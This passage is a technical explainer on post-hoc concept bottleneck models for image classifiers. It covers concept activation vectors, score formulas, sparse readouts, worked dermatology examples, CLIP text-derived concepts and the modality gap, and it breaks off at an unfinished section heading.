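# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models: concept directions, faithful concepts and the accuracy of decisions

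## What is a concept bottleneck, and why add one to a network that is already trained?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of named properties, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those scores alone. The narrow layer of scores is called the bottleneck because all information about the input has to pass through it. For example, a model for skin lesions might score a photograph for "blue-whitish veil", "irregular streaks" and a few other signs that dermatologists look for, then use those scores to label the lesion benign or malignant. A doctor can read the scores, see which ones led to the diagnosis and dispute them individually. The doctor can't do this with an ordinary neural network, because the numbers it computes between the pixels and the diagnosis have no names.

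The original concept bottleneck models had the concepts built in during training. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (post-hoc CBM) starts from an already trained network, leaves its weights unchanged, and adds the concept scores and a final rule on top. Most of the research is on image classification.

### Embeddings, linear classifiers and directions

Google's Derm Foundation network takes in a skin image of 448 by 448 pixels and outputs a list of 6,144 numbers (*Derm Foundation model card*). Such a list is called an embedding, written *z*, and its length is *d*. The network that computes it is the backbone, which is frozen when its weights no longer change. Steiner and Pilgrim (2024), in *Health-specific embedding tools for dermatology and pathology*, describe embeddings as compressed vectors that capture the important features of an image. A single entry rarely has a meaning that a person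 could put into words.

Derm Foundation does not make diagnoses, so a user who wants one has to train a classifier on the embeddings. The simplest choice is a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the embedding *z* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*, giving *w* · *z* + *b*. If the result is above zero, the lesion is classified as malignant, otherwise as benign. Geometrically, each image is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and the classifier divides that space with a flat boundary. The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the malignant side.

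A linear classifier trained on the internal features of a network is often called a linear probe. The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers because they measure a layer without affecting the network. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, their probes misclassified 94% of validation images at an early layer and 31% at the last layer tested. Later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones, so the improvement comes from how the information is arranged. Alain and Bengio attribute this to the linear last layer of an ordinary classifier, which leads training to push the features just before it into a form that a flat boundary can divide.

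A probe can be trained to detect classes other than those the network was trained on. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used probes to find concepts. An analyst collects images that show a concept, such as striped objects, and random images as counterexamples. The analyst runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. It points from "not striped" towards "striped" in embedding space. The same method, applied to lesions with and without a blue-whitish veil, gives a veil direction *v*. The inner product *v* · *z* is then a new lesion's concept score for the veil.

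Treating a concept as a direction assumes that one straight line through the backbone's embedding space tracks the concept. The method returns a vector whether or not this is true, and Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images will yield a concept activation vector (CAV). They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and kept only concepts whose measured influence on a class stayed consistent across the runs.

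The field defines concepts broadly. In the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) includes any notion that natural language can describe and that people can attach to an input as a label, such as a scene, object, part, material, texture or colour.

### The original concept bottleneck model

Classifiers based decisions on named attributes before the term "concept bottleneck" existed. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) compared faces by 65 traits such as age and hair colour. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used 85 attributes to recognise animals without any training images of them. Neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate than such systems.

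Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in a modern network in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first part of their model maps an input to concepts, and the second maps the predicted concepts to the target. To build one, they take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and train that layer to match concept labels. Every training image must have these labels, but at test time the model needs only the image.

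"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways to train a model whose first part predicts concepts from the input and whose second part predicts the target from those concepts. In the *independent* scheme, the second part learns from the true concept labels, although it receives predicted ones at test time. In the *sequential* scheme, it learns from the predictions of the already trained first part, so it can adapt to that part's mistakes. In the *joint* scheme, both parts train together on a weighted sum of the two errors, so the model can shift its concepts somewhat away from their labels if that helps it predict the target.

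Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was grading the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-ray records, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was naming the species in 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the models' errors, so lower is better. For the x-rays, these are root mean square errors (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades, on a scale from 0 to 3. All the bottleneck models here had their weights trained on concept labels, so none is post-hoc.

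| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error rate) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard network, concepts read off by a linear probe | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the x-rays. On the birds it cost between two and seven percentage points.

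The design adds the option of correcting a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value and have the second part of the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depended on each value representing the concept it was named after. In a joint model trained to favour the grade heavily over the concepts, putting in the true values made the grades slightly worse.

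### Reasons for adding the bottleneck afterwards

The main practical obstacle to the original design is that it needs concept labels. Kumar and colleagues paid online workers to label faces, gave each job to three people and kept only unanimous answers. They got over 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for less than $5,000. Anyone can see whether a face has glasses, but labelling the knee x-rays required radiologists. The bird labels came from single crowdworkers without expertise, and were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. Most tasks have no concept labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) worked with HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images that has diagnoses but no concept labels, so a bottleneck model of the original kind can't be trained on it. They took eight concepts, including the blue-whitish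 veil, from a different dermatology dataset.

Accuracy is a second reason. A hospital with a good classifier has little incentive to replace it with an interpretable but less accurate one, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that the original concept bottleneck models are often less accurate than unrestricted networks. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists this gap among the field's main problems. Adding the bottleneck after training leaves the original network intact, as a benchmark and as a fallback when the concepts prove insufficient. It does not automatically close the accuracy gap, because the final rule still uses only the concept scores.

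Another reason to start with a trained network is that some, such as Derm Foundation, already exist. For HAM10000, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a network that another group had trained, and did not train it further. Someone who reuses a backbone this way needs only enough labelled examples to find the concept directions and fit a small final rule, and doesn't have to train a large network again.

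### What Koh and colleagues warned about

The last row of the table shows the risk of this shortcut. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to recover the concepts from the activations of standard networks trained without any concepts. The probes did worse than the bottleneck models on both tasks. On the birds, the average concept error was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the bottleneck models, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, was 0.77 compared with 0.92. On the x-rays, the concept error was 0.68 compared with 0.53, on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. A network that has never had to represent bone spurs may not do so in a form that a linear probe can detect.

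The x-ray result deserves more weight than the one on birds. Because of the majority vote, all birds of a species carry the same concept labels, whatever the photograph shows. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-wide labels with the original annotations of individual images and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. To reach a concept error of 3%, a model therefore has to fill in what is typical of the species rather than report only what is visible. The knee labels belong to individual x-rays and do not have this flaw. For both birds and x-rays, however, Koh and colleagues probed networks tuned to a single narrow task, and a backbone with broader training might hold more of the concepts.

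Their other objection applies even to perfect probes. Knowing that a linear combination of neurons predicts "narrow joint space" very well does not tell us how to change the activations so that the network treats the joint space as wide while everything else stays the same. Without a way to do that, it is hard to test whether the concept affects the network's grade at all. Koh and colleagues call such interpretations "suggestive but fraught".

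*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a way to intervene on an ordinary trained network. The method trains a probe on a small validation set with concept labels. When a user corrects the concept values, the method searches for the activation vector closest to the original for which the probe predicts the corrected values. The remaining layers of the network then compute a new output from that vector. The objection is therefore no longer the barrier it was in 2020, though the edit can only be as good as the probe. If the probe has learned to detect something other than the joint space, the edit will change that other thing.

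A post-hoc concept bottleneck model replaces the network's final layer with a readout, usually a sparse linear rule, that receives only the concept scores, so changing a score changes the decision by construction. But the new model now makes the decision, and an explanation of that decision may not hold for the network that supplied the embeddings.

### Three questions to keep apart

Concept fidelity is how well the concept scores match the true concepts. In the skin classifier, the veil score should be high on lesions that have a veil and low on those that do not. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a mapping from embeddings to concept scores as faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts over the task's own inputs. The choice of inputs matters because a veil direction learned from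 one clinic's photographs may work well on those but badly on another clinic's. Checking fidelity requires concept labels on the task's own images, and people usually choose a post-hoc model because they lack such labels.

Ordinary accuracy is how often the final decision is right, and diagnoses alone are enough to measure it. Researchers report it far more often than fidelity, but it is a poor substitute. Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that a readout fitted to the scores can predict well even when the concept directions are random.

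*Does the decision use the concepts as named?* A model can do well on the other two questions and still fail this one. Saralajew and colleagues, who mostly studied models trained end to end, describe two ways this can happen. The readout may use information about the class that the concepts do not express, for instance in small variations in the scores (researchers call this information leakage). Or the score for "curved beak" may be usually correct but depend little on the beak, because it is computed from the species' overall appearance. A birdwatcher who inspects the beak and corrects that score then changes a number that the readout was trained to use as evidence of the species.

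Measurements by Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Classifiers that received only the ground-truth concept annotations for each image in the bird dataset named the right species at most 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and an image model may legitimately pick up degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Even so, the named concepts alone do not account for the reported accuracy.

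The third question is especially relevant to a post-hoc model with linear scores and a linear readout. Tapli and colleagues observe that two consecutive linear steps combine into one, so the whole model is equivalent to a single linear probe on the embedding. The concepts constrain such a model only if a short list of directions, or a sparse readout, limits which probes it can be equivalent to.

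## How is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model built?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train their PCBM in two stages. They first find a vector for each concept in the embedding space of a frozen backbone, then fit a classifier to the concept scores that those vectors produce. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) describe many concept bottleneck models as a list of directions followed by a linear classifier. The post-hoc models among them differ mainly in where the directions come from.

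### Step 1: choose the concepts

The builder starts with a list of *K* concepts, which a domain expert can write or an algorithm can propose. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two benchmarks of small everyday photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of images labelled with visual concepts. These cover objects such as dogs, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blurriness. For the birds, they used the same 112 concepts as Koh and colleagues. The eight skin-lesion concepts came from the Derm7pt dataset.

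This list limits everything that follows, because the readout never receives any part of the embedding that the *K* vectors miss.

### Step 2: find a vector for each concept

The builder learns each concept's vector with Kim and colleagues' method, using 50 images that show the concept and 50 that do not. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments, only the bird images came from the task's own dataset.

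The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), whose boundary leaves as wide a gap as possible between the two groups of embeddings. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, write out what it minimises. If *t* is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, the quantity is

average of max(0, 1 − *t*(*w* · *z* + *b*)) + λ‖*w*‖

The first term is zero for an example that lies on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare, and grows the further an example strays. The second term keeps the weight vector *w* short. The gap is 2/‖*w*‖ wide, so a short vector means a wide gap, and λ sets how much the width counts against individual mistakes. The fitted *w* becomes the concept vector *c*ᵢ. Stacking all *K* vectors as rows gives the concept bank *C*, a matrix with *K* rows and *d* columns. (Some models skip the images and get the vector from a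 text encoder.)

The bird backbone, a ResNet18, has embeddings with 512 entries. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 training images, however they are labeled. Perfect separation of those images is therefore no evidence that the backbone represents the concept, which can only be tested on images held back from the fit. The penalty also matters, because it selects one boundary from the many that separate the training images. The code that Yuksekgonul and colleagues released tries five penalty settings, from 0.001 to 10.

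### Step 3: compute the scores

The score of an image for concept *i* is

*s*ᵢ = (*z* · *c*ᵢ) / ‖*c*ᵢ‖²

An image's score for a concept is the length of its embedding along the concept vector, measured in units of that vector's length. The score is not a probability. In an illustration by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a photograph of a zebra scores 0.8 for stripes, 1.2 for horse and −0.5 for hands.

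Each concept score is the dot product of the embedding and the concept vector, divided by the vector's squared length, so doubling the vector's length halves the score. An SVM's vector is shorter when the gap between examples with and without the concept is wider, so concepts that are easy to separate tend to get larger scores.

The formula also leaves out the SVM's constant *b*, so a score of zero does not mark the boundary between "present" and "absent". Suppose the veil vector is (2, 0, 0) and its SVM has a constant of −4. A lesion whose embedding starts with 1 gets a veil score of 2/4 = 0.5, which suggests the veil is weakly present, but the SVM computes 2 − 4 = −2 and classifies it as absent. The readout has its own constants and can make up for the missing one, but a doctor reading the scores cannot. The software library PyTorch Concepts has a ready-made version of this step, *torch_concepts.nn.CAVEmbeddingToConcept*,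 that avoids the problem. It fits a logistic regression for each concept, rescales the vector to length one and keeps the constant, so the score is the signed distance to the boundary and a positive score always means "present".

### Step 4: fit a sparse readout

The builder now computes the scores of every training image and fits a linear classifier to them. With *M* classes, the classifier has a matrix *W* of *M* × *K* weights and a list *b* of *M* constants. It turns the scores *s* into one number per class, *Ws* + *b*. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The fit minimises

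average of *L*(*Ws* + *b*, *y*) + (λ / *KM*) · [α‖*W*‖₁ + (1 − α)‖*W*‖₂²]

Here *y* is the true class and *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The term in brackets is the elastic-net penalty, a mixture of the sum of the weights' absolute values and the sum of their squares. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the penalty consists almost entirely of the absolute-value term.

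That choice makes the readout sparse. Under the absolute-value term, shrinking a weight by a given amount reduces the penalty equally whatever the weight's size, so a weight stays nonzero only if it improves predictions enough to offset its penalty. Under the squared term, the reduction gets smaller as the weight approaches zero, so weights become small without reaching zero.

Sparsity matters more for tasks with many concepts and classes. Eight concepts and two classes need at most 16 weights, which a person can read in full. The bird model, with 112 concepts and 200 classes, has 22,400. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned λ on a held-out part of the training data and got very different values, 2 for the HAM10000 skin lesions and 0.01 for the birds. There is no rule for how sparse the weights should be. In the notes to their code, they suggest trying different values and looking at the resulting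 weights, which they say can be tedious.

| Stage | What the builder fits | What stays fixed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | One linear SVM per concept | Backbone | Concept present or absent, for about 100 images per concept |
| Readout | Weights *W* and constants *b* | Backbone and concept vectors | Classes of the task's training images |

The hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a residual path in a third stage and leaves the other parts as they are.

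The concept vectors are fixed before the class labels are used, so the labels cannot shift the concepts away from their meanings, as they can in joint training. The second stage also cannot correct a bad concept vector. The readout learns to predict the class from the scores it gets, as in the sequential scheme.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the embedding has three entries, the concepts are blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks, and the classes are malignant and benign. The veil vector is *c*₁ = (2, 0, 0), the streak vector is *c*₂ = (1, 1, 0), and a new lesion has the embedding *z* = (3, 1, 2).

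For the veil, *z* · *c*₁ = 6 and ‖*c*₁‖² = 4, so the score is 1.5. For the streaks, *z* · *c*₂ = 4 and ‖*c*₂‖² = 2, so the score is 2. The third entry of the embedding affects neither score, so any information it carries is lost.

Suppose the fitted readout is:

- malignant logit = 0.8 × veil + 1.0 × streaks − 1.6
- benign logit = −0.4 × veil + 0 × streaks + 1.2

The malignant logit is 1.2 + 2.0 − 1.6 = 1.6, and the benign logit is −0.6 + 0 + 1.2 = 0.6. Softmax turns the difference of 1.0 into a 73% probability of malignant. To explain the decision, one subtracts the benign row from the malignant row and lists the terms.

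| Term | Difference in weights | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Irregular streaks | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Constants | | | −2.8 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

Both concepts count toward malignant, the streaks slightly more than the veil. Substituting the formulas for the scores gives the same total directly from the embedding: 1.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 − 2.8 = 1.0. This calculation is a single linear probe, and Tapli and colleagues observed that such a model is equivalent to one. The concepts restrict the probe to weighted sums of *c*₁ and *c*₂ and let us divide its output into named parts.

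### The scores are not coordinates

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe step 3 as a projection onto the concept subspace, meaning the set of all weighted sums of the concept vectors. In linear algebra, projecting onto a subspace normally means finding the point in it that is closest to *z*. If no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others, that point is

*Cᵀ*(*CCᵀ*)⁻¹*Cz*

and its coordinates are *a* = (*CCᵀ*)⁻¹*Cz*. They give the amount of each concept vector that one has to add up to reach the point. A PCBM computes something simpler. It projects *z* onto each concept's line separately, which in matrix form is *s* = *D*⁻¹*Cz*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of the squared lengths.

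The two formulas differ only in that one uses *CCᵀ* where the other uses *D*. The entries of *CCᵀ* are the inner products of all pairs of concept vectors. If the vectors are orthogonal, every entry off the diagonal is zero, so *CCᵀ* equals *D* and the scores are the coordinates. The vectors are not necessarily orthogonal, because each SVM learns its vector independently.

In the example, the closest point to *z* in the concept subspace is (3, 1, 0), which is one veil vector plus one streak vector. The coordinates are therefore (1, 1), while the scores are (1.5, 2). Adding 1.5 veil vectors and 2 streak vectors gives (5, 2, 0), which overshoots (3, 1, 0) because the two vectors overlap and each score includes the full overlap.

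Other methods try to rebuild the embedding from a list of directions. Rocchi and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders, which discover directions without concept labels, do this with a limit on how many directions each input may use. When they compare sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, they assume that scores are never negative, but the PCBM formula can give negative scores, such as the zebra's −0.5 for hands.

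The choice between scores and coordinates hardly affects accuracy, as long as the builder fits the readout to whichever numbers the model uses. The coordinates are a fixed linear function of the scores, *a* = (*CCᵀ*)⁻¹*Ds*, which in the example gives *a*₁ = 2*s*₁ − *s*₂ and *a*₂ = −2*s*₁ + 2*s*₂. A readout *Va* + *b* on the coordinates therefore equals a readout on the scores with the weights *V*(*CCᵀ*)⁻¹*D*. Every linear rule on one set of numbers has an exact counterpart on the other, so without a penalty the best fit makes the same predictions either way. In their study of faithfulness, Schmalwasser and colleagues similarly argue that a readout with the right weights reverses the concept projection and recovers the original embedding if the embeddings occupy few enough dimensions.

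The penalty weakens this equivalence, because a rule that is sparse on the scores need not be sparse on the coordinates. Rewritten for the coordinates, the example's readout becomes:

- malignant logit = 1.8*a*₁ + 1.4*a*₂ − 1.6
- benign logit = −0.4*a*₁ − 0.2*a*₂ + 1.2

The logits are still 1.6 and 0.6, but the zero weight is gone. The contributions are now 2.2 for the veil and 1.6 for the streaks, so the veil ranks first. The same prediction therefore has two explanations that rank the concepts differently.

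Each explanation is correct for a different kind of change. If a doctor raises the veil score by one and leaves the streak score alone, the difference between the logits grows by 1.2, which is the weight on the veil score. If the embedding moves by one veil vector, to (5, 1, 2), both scores rise by one and the difference grows by 2.2, which is the weight on the veil coordinate.

Without refitting, the readout lacks this protection. For the coordinates (1, 1), the original readout gives a malignant logit of 0.2 and a benign logit of 0.8, so the diagnosis changes from malignant to benign.

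### What the weights show

Each weight in the readout is the amount a logit changes per unit change in one score when the other scores stay the same. In the skin model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks had the largest weights for malignant. Typical pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules favoured benign. Dermatologists associate the same signs with the same diagnoses. In the CIFAR models, predictions of "rose" relied on the concepts flower, thorns and red.

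Such agreement is reassuring, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the weights "may not reflect the causal effect" of a concept, partly because concepts interact. A veil does not make a lesion malignant, and a large weight on the veil score shows only that the score helps to predict the label in the training data. The weight does not show whether the score responds to veils at all.

A zero weight is just as easy to misread. If the scores for irregular streaks and atypical networks rise and fall together, the penalty can set one concept's weight to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, even though that concept may be as informative as the one that stays.

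Comparing the sizes of weights is also risky, because a concept whose scores barely vary can have a large weight and little influence. Multiplying each weight by its score, as in the worked example, only partly solves this, because the result depends on where the score's zero is set. If the veil SVM's constant of −4 were included, the lesion's veil score would be (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5 instead of 1.5. The veil's contribution would fall from 1.8 to 0.6, but the prediction would not change because the remaining 1.2 would move into the constants.

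### Other ways to find a concept vector

An SVM is one of several ways to turn two sets of embeddings into a vector. Logistic regression also fits a flat boundary, but it models the probability that the concept is present as 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *z* + *b*)) and picks the weights that make the observed labels most likely. Every example influences its boundary, whereas an SVM's boundary depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge.

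The simplest alternative is to subtract the average embedding of the images without the concept from the average embedding of the images with it, which requires no classifier. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heat maps of concepts, uses this difference of means and cites work from 2019 that found it more robust to perturbations than an SVM.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) explain in *FastCAV* how the approaches are related. Fisher's linear discriminant has the weight vector Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and Σ describes how the embeddings spread around them. If the spread is equal in all directions, Σ⁻¹ only changes the vector's length, and the discriminant points the same way as the difference of means. Otherwise, the discriminant gives less weight to directions in which the embeddings vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. A linear SVM is equivalent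 to the same discriminant computed only on the SVM's edge examples, and in high-dimensional spaces most examples are edge examples.

Noise can turn a classifier's direction far from the concept's direction. Pahde and colleagues analyse a two-dimensional case in which the concept shifts the embedding along the first axis, while unrelated noise runs along a diagonal. With noise at 45 degrees and little other variation (a variance of 0.1 in each direction), the best separating direction under their formula is about (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees from the first axis. This direction separates the groups better because it leans away from the noise. The difference of means stays on the first axis.

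Pahde and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, to measure how each embedding changed. In every convolutional layer of a VGG16 network and on all three of their controlled datasets, the difference of means matched the true change more closely than the SVM vector did. The SVM vector better separated images with the concept from images without it.

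*FastCAV* compares the methods on speed and consistency. Its vector runs from the average of all images to the average of the concept images, which is the same direction as the difference of means. Across seven large image networks, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 with the SVM vector, or an angle of about 26 to 36 degrees. The two vectors separated concept images from random ones about equally well. A smaller test on chest x-rays, with concepts taken from radiologists' reports, also included a sparse form of logistic regression.

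| Method | Accuracy on the concept | Similarity between repeated runs | Seconds per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (*FastCAV*) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.006 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.50 | 6.370 |
| Linear SVM | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.439 |

The averages are clearly more repeatable, partly because only the random images changed between runs in the main experiments, so the average of the concept images stayed the same. A repeatable vector can still be wrong. The time saved matters most for the layers in the main experiments, which have over 100,000 entries on average, and much less for a PCBM that fits its SVMs once on a few hundred or a few thousand entries.

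Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifier vectors for post-hoc CBMs. They argue that the scores should show whether a concept is present, that classifier vectors do this better, and that the readout can still work with a vector that deviates from the true direction. This holds for accuracy with a refitted readout. It is less convincing for predicting how the decision changes when the concept itself changes in the image, because this depends on the direction in which the concept moves the embedding. Their experiments covered sensitivity tests and the removal of unwanted shortcuts from trained networks, but did not include a bottleneck model.

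## Where do the concepts come from when nobody has labelled them?

Finding a concept vector with an SVM takes about 100 labelled images per concept, which is manageable for eight signs of skin disease. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Labelling 100 images for each concept would take about 450,000 labels. Builders who can't collect that many take concept vectors from a text encoder, train on labels from another model (surrogate labels), or use an algorithm to find directions in the backbone and name them afterwards.

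### Concept vectors from text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. As *Cross the Gap* (2025) describes, each batch contains *N* images with their captions, and training raises the cosine similarity of the *N* correct pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* wrong ones. A photograph of a zebra therefore ends up closer to "a zebra in the grass" than to "a red bus".

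Yuksekgonul and colleagues used this to do without concept images. Their vector for stripes is the text encoder's output for the word "stripes". The rest of the PCBM stays the same, provided that the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder. The builder then needs only a list of words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took theirs from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge with links such as "cat" to "whiskers". For each class, they collected the terms linked to it by five relations: "has a", "is a", "part of", "has property" and "made of". This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes.

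This procedure doesn't check whether CLIP can recognise the concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP good at everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but less reliable for specialised ones such as the blue-whitish veil. The method is therefore weakest in fields like dermatology, where labels are expensive.

The wording of a concept's text matters too. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, used several CLIP models to rank about a million video frames for 190 search queries, then made small changes to the queries and ranked the frames again. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results a great deal, and even adding a full stop changed them somewhat. A text-derived concept vector works like such a query, so "stripes" and "striped pattern" may rank the same images differently. A likely reason, based on *Cross the Gap*, is that CLIP's training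 compares texts only with images, so two texts for the same concept can be equally close to the right image and still be far from each other.

Text vectors can also provide concepts for backbones other than CLIP. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues passed ImageNet images through both CLIP and another network, and trained one linear layer to predict the CLIP embedding from the other network's embedding. Training the layer requires no concept labels, and any word can then be used as a concept. On a dataset with 28 labelled attributes, the concept scores had an average AUROC of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors may come from the linear layer rather than from CLIP or the backbone.

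### The gap between images and text

CLIP's two encoders share a space but occupy different parts of it. A flat boundary can separate the image embeddings from the text embeddings, even when they describe the same things. Researchers call this the modality gap. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models it by splitting each embedding into the average for its type and an offset for its content. An image is *z* = μ_img + *u*, and a concept's text vector is *c* = μ_text + *v*. Their inner product, which is the concept score when *c* has length one, then has four parts:

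*z* · *c* = μ_img · μ_text + μ_img · *v* + *u* · μ_text + *u* · *v*

Only *u* · *v* compares the content of the image with the meaning of the word. The term μ_img · μ_text is the same for all images and concepts. The term μ_img · *v* shifts a concept's score by the same amount on every image, and *u* · μ_text shifts an image's scores by the same amount for every concept.

In an invented example, the unwanted terms for a photograph of a striped shirt add up to 0.15 for "stripes" and 0.22 for "animal", while *u* · *v* is 0.05 for "stripes" and −0.01 for "animal". The scores are then 0.20 and 0.21, which wrongly ranks "animal" above "stripes". A refitted readout can cancel each concept's fixed offset, as it can with the missing SVM constant, but a person reading the scores cannot.

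*CHOQOLATE* (2026), which builds a bottleneck from CLIP similarities, rescales each concept so that its lowest score on the training set becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This removes the constant offset in each concept's scores, but it can mislead readers because every concept now scores 1 on some training image, even if no training image shows the concept.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how the gap arises. The training loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption, but it is almost as low when each image is closer to its own caption than to any other. Before training, images and texts form two tight, separate clusters. Training first flattens each cluster along the line that joins them, then aligns the clusters only in the other directions. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a constant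 offset remains between the clusters, at right angles to the variation within each one.

If the offset were exactly like this, it would be easy to remove. Moving all texts towards the images by the same amount would not change which text is nearest to an image. Chowers and colleagues prove that this would leave accuracy unchanged and make predictions more robust to small disturbances, and they found that robustness improved on many real models. *Hide and Seek* subtracts an estimate of μ_text from each text vector. In the formula above, this removes *u* · μ_text but leaves μ_img · *v*, which disappears only if the builder also subtracts the image average.

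Other work found that image and text embeddings differ by more than the offset between their averages. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the two averages together in steps on ten image classification datasets. The gap shrank steadily, but accuracy eventually fell. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that matching the averages left the distance between the two distributions almost unchanged. Centring is a sensible first correction, but similarity still does not measure whether the concept is present.

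### Training on CLIP's similarities

Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP only to produce training targets, so their Label-free CBM works with any backbone and does not need CLIP after training. The method takes the class names, the task's training images and a frozen backbone as inputs.

The concept list comes from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. For each class, they ask it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then delete:

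- concepts longer than 30 characters
- concepts whose text embedding is too similar to a class name (cosine similarity above 0.85) or to another concept (above 0.9)
- concepts that score low in CLIP even on the five training images that match them best.

Next, they compute CLIP's similarity between every training image and every remaining concept. A new linear layer *W*, with one row per concept, must reproduce these similarities from the backbone's embeddings. For one concept, let *q* be the list of the layer's scores on all training images and *p* the list of CLIP's similarities. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and take the cosine similarity of the results:

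sim = (*q*³ · *p*³) / (‖*q*³‖ ‖*p*³‖)

Training adjusts *W*, whose rows are the concept vectors, to maximize the sum of these similarities over all concepts.

Cubing gives far more weight to the images that best match a concept. If both lists have a 3 for one image and a 1 for another, the first image has 9 times the influence of the second in an ordinary cosine similarity and 729 times after cubing. The layer therefore mostly learns to pick out the images with extreme CLIP scores. Standardising also removes the fixed amount that the modality gap adds to each concept's scores, because that amount is the same for every image. It does not remove anything that raises an image's scores on all concepts.

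After training, Oikarinen and colleagues drop every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, then fit a sparse readout with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. They chose the cut-off by hand to indicate which scores are interpretable, but similarity only measures agreement with CLIP. If CLIP gives "seagull" a high score on every beach photo, a layer that does the same passes the cut-off.

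*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same cubed-similarity objective to train its concept layer to match CLIP's predictions.

### Training on yes-or-no labels

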